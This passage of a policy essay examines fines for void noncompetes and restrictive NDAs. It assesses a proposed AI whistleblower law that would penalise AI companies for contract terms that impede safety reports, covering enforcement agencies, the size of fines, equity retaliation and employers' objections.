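Several states that once only voided certain noncompetes now also fine employers for using them. Since 2024, California has made it unlawful even to include a void noncompete in an employment contract. The state can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and workers can sue and recover their legal fees. Colorado fines employers $5,000 for each worker they present with a void noncompete, though a judge can reduce the fine if the employer acted in good faith. The Illinois attorney general can seek $5,000 per violation from employers that make a practice of using void noncompetes.

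Under Washington State law, an employer must pay the worker at least $5,000 plus legal fees if a court rewrites a noncompete or enforces only part of it. An employer that asks for five years in the hope that a judge will cut the term to one therefore risks a penalty that it would not face in most other states.

Unlike the SEC's rule, these laws also let workers sue, so enforcement can continue when a regulator loses interest. But a worker has to know that a term is void before suing over it, and most workers don't know this.

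We also lack evidence that the fines have changed employers' contracts. The surveys that found noncompetes to be as common in California as elsewhere date from 2014 and 2017, before the state adopted these specific penalties. They are good evidence that voiding a term does not remove it from contracts, but they don't measure the effect of fines. Repeating the 2017 survey of employers would be a simple way to find out.

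### A similar ban for AI companies

In July 2026, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a research group, proposed adding a version of the SEC's rule to the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The draft by Gitau and colleagues would bar employers from impeding or discouraging protected reports, including by "imposing, maintaining, enforcing, or threatening to enforce" an agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict such reports.

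The word "maintaining" would extend the ban to old contracts, so a company that left an overbroad 2021 NDA in place would be breaking the law even if it never asked anyone to sign another. The phrase "could reasonably be understood" bases the test on how an employee would read the agreement, not how a judge would interpret it, so a vague savings clause deep in the document might not be enough. SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts is looser on this point and protects fewer employees.

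Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and up to $10,000 for an individual. The Secretary of Labor would impose them after a hearing. Executives who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger.

However, the draft's fines apply only to violations of "subsection (a)", the bill's ban on retaliation. Gitau and colleagues do not specify where the ban on impeding reports would go. If Congress put it in a different subsection, a company could break it without risking the fine. Naming both bans in the penalty clause would prevent this.

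### Who would enforce it?

The Labor Department is a natural choice to enforce such penalties because it already investigates retaliation under more than 20 federal laws. But its whistleblower office has little experience of punishing employers for their contract terms. GAO reports that the office takes no direct action against restrictive NDAs unless an employer uses them to retaliate, although it refuses to approve settlements that would stop people from reporting to the government. Staff could judge whether a contract allows such reports without understanding AI, but they would need a way to see the contracts, since employees who believe an NDA is binding are unlikely to send it in.

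The SEC has the experience, but it can act only on matters connected with securities law. Its recent record also shows the danger of relying on one agency. A new chairman can nearly stop enforcement without changing the rule, and employees cannot sue under it themselves. Congress could reduce this risk by letting employees and state attorneys general sue as well.

An AI company facing a large fine from the Secretary of Labor would probably challenge it in court under *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use its own judges to fine someone for securities fraud, because the defendant had a right to a jury. Congress could avoid the dispute by having the Department of Labor sue in federal court.

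The ban would not cover most public warnings, because it applies only to reports that the Act protects, and the current bill does not protect disclosures to the press. Gitau and colleagues' separate amendment would protect going public as a last resort, but it would also make the ban harder to obey. Every NDA would then need an exception for public disclosures in cases of imminent danger or failed reports, and a company could be fined for describing those conditions badly. A ban on asking employees not to criticise the company's safety practices would be easier to follow and to enforce, because an inspector could check for it by reading the contract.

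### Would a fine matter to a company this large?

A fine like Foot Locker's $148,000 would not work better. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the figure Gitau and colleagues use to describe the industry, takes in that much in about 16 minutes and takes in $18 million in less than a day and a half. A fine of 1% of its annual revenue would be $50 million.

Even a $50 million fine might not deter a company determined to keep people quiet. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in August 2026, so a warning that lowered its value by 0.1% would cost its shareholders $852 million. But few companies are likely to make that calculation. Many unenforceable terms survive because a company copied an old form and had no reason to check it. Removing the term costs almost nothing, so a modest fine may be enough to make a careless company check its contracts. Deterring a company that uses the terms deliberately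 would take a much larger fine, or a real chance that an executive would be held personally responsible.

The phrase "for each violation" could also make the maximum penalty absurdly high. If each signed agreement counted as a violation, a company that had used a bad form 148 times could owe 148% of its annual revenue. A court probably wouldn't allow that, and the company could spend years disputing how to count violations. Congress could count each version of a form as one violation, however many people had signed it.

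Publicity may matter as much as financial penalties. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms within days of the first news report, before any regulator had acted. A public finding that a company had broken the law would also give its recruits and current staff a reason to read their contracts. But press attention depends on somebody leaking the documents, whereas an agency with the power to demand them would not have to wait for a leak.

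### Treating the loss of equity as retaliation

A fine goes to the government and does not restore what a whistleblower has lost, which for AI staff is often equity. The federal bill would give double back pay to people who suffer retaliation, and Gitau and colleagues want it to specify that back pay includes "equity or equity-like compensation". They argue that a $600,000 payout would matter little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock for its staff.

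In the earlier illustration, an employee whose company withheld $2 million of equity faced an expected cost of $400,000, mostly in legal fees, despite having a 95% chance of winning. The bill would let winners recover their legal costs, which would leave a 5% chance of losing $2.3 million, an expected cost of $115,000. If the court also awarded double the equity, a winner would end up $2 million ahead. The employee would still have to pay a lawyer during the case, or find one willing to wait for payment.

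The wording on back pay would work best alongside the sentence on equity clawbacks that Sayidali and colleagues want to add. The back pay wording determines how much a company owes, and their sentence removes any doubt that the company acted unlawfully.

Neither proposal clearly covers a company that leaves a critic's shares alone but excludes the critic from the next tender offer, as OpenAI threatened to do. The critic has lost no equity, so there may be nothing to double. Better wording would also bar employers from delaying vesting, blocking a sale or offering worse terms because of a protected report. Courts would then have to value the missed sale, but the tender offer's published price would make that easier than valuing most private shares.

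### Employers' objections

Employers complain that the standard is too vague. A commentary on JD Supra objected that the SEC fined KBR over general wording that never singled out the agency. An article in the National Law Review pointed out that, read literally, the rule would forbid an airline to delay a whistleblower's flight to a meeting with SEC staff. It also argued that Congress had banned only retaliation, so the SEC may have gone beyond its powers. A federal court in New York rejected that argument in *SEC v. Collector's Coffee* (2021), but the Supreme Court has since told judges to give less weight to agencies' interpretations of the law.

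Congress could answer the second point by putting the ban in the statute, as the AI proposal would. Vagueness is a fairer criticism of that proposal, because "discourage" could cover a manager's remark as well as a contract. An official model clause would help. If a company used the clause prominently and didn't undercut it elsewhere, the law could presume that its contract was acceptable. KBR's replacement wording has given employers something close to a model clause since 2015. Foot Locker's agreement shows why the second condition is necessary, because it allowed reports in one sentence and took away the reward in the next.

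A stronger objection is that employers can be punished for terms they have already removed. Above the Law's *The SEC Doesn't Like Your Employment Agreements* (2017) recounts that BlackRock removed its waiver of rewards in March 2016, during a routine review and before the SEC contacted it, but was still fined the following year. Punishing companies that correct their own mistakes could persuade others to keep quiet about theirs.

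But correcting the form helps only people who have not signed yet. Nobody has told those who signed the old version that it no longer applies. When the SEC (2015) announced the KBR settlement, it told other employers to amend "existing and historical agreements" too. A reasonable compromise would be to spare a company the fine if, within, say, six months of finding the problem, it wrote to everyone who had signed the old form. This would give the company a reason to come forward and let former employees know that the old terms no longer apply.

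Companies also worry about losing legitimate secrecy, but under the SEC's rule KBR was able to keep its confidentiality statement by adding an exception. An AI company could do the same and still sue an engineer who sold its source code. The risk to secrecy is greater if the ban also covers terms that block public disclosures, because a company afraid of a fine might write an exception so wide that the company could no longer protect dangerous technical details. That is a reason to attach the heaviest fines to terms that block reports to the authorities, since employers have the least to lose by allowing those reports.
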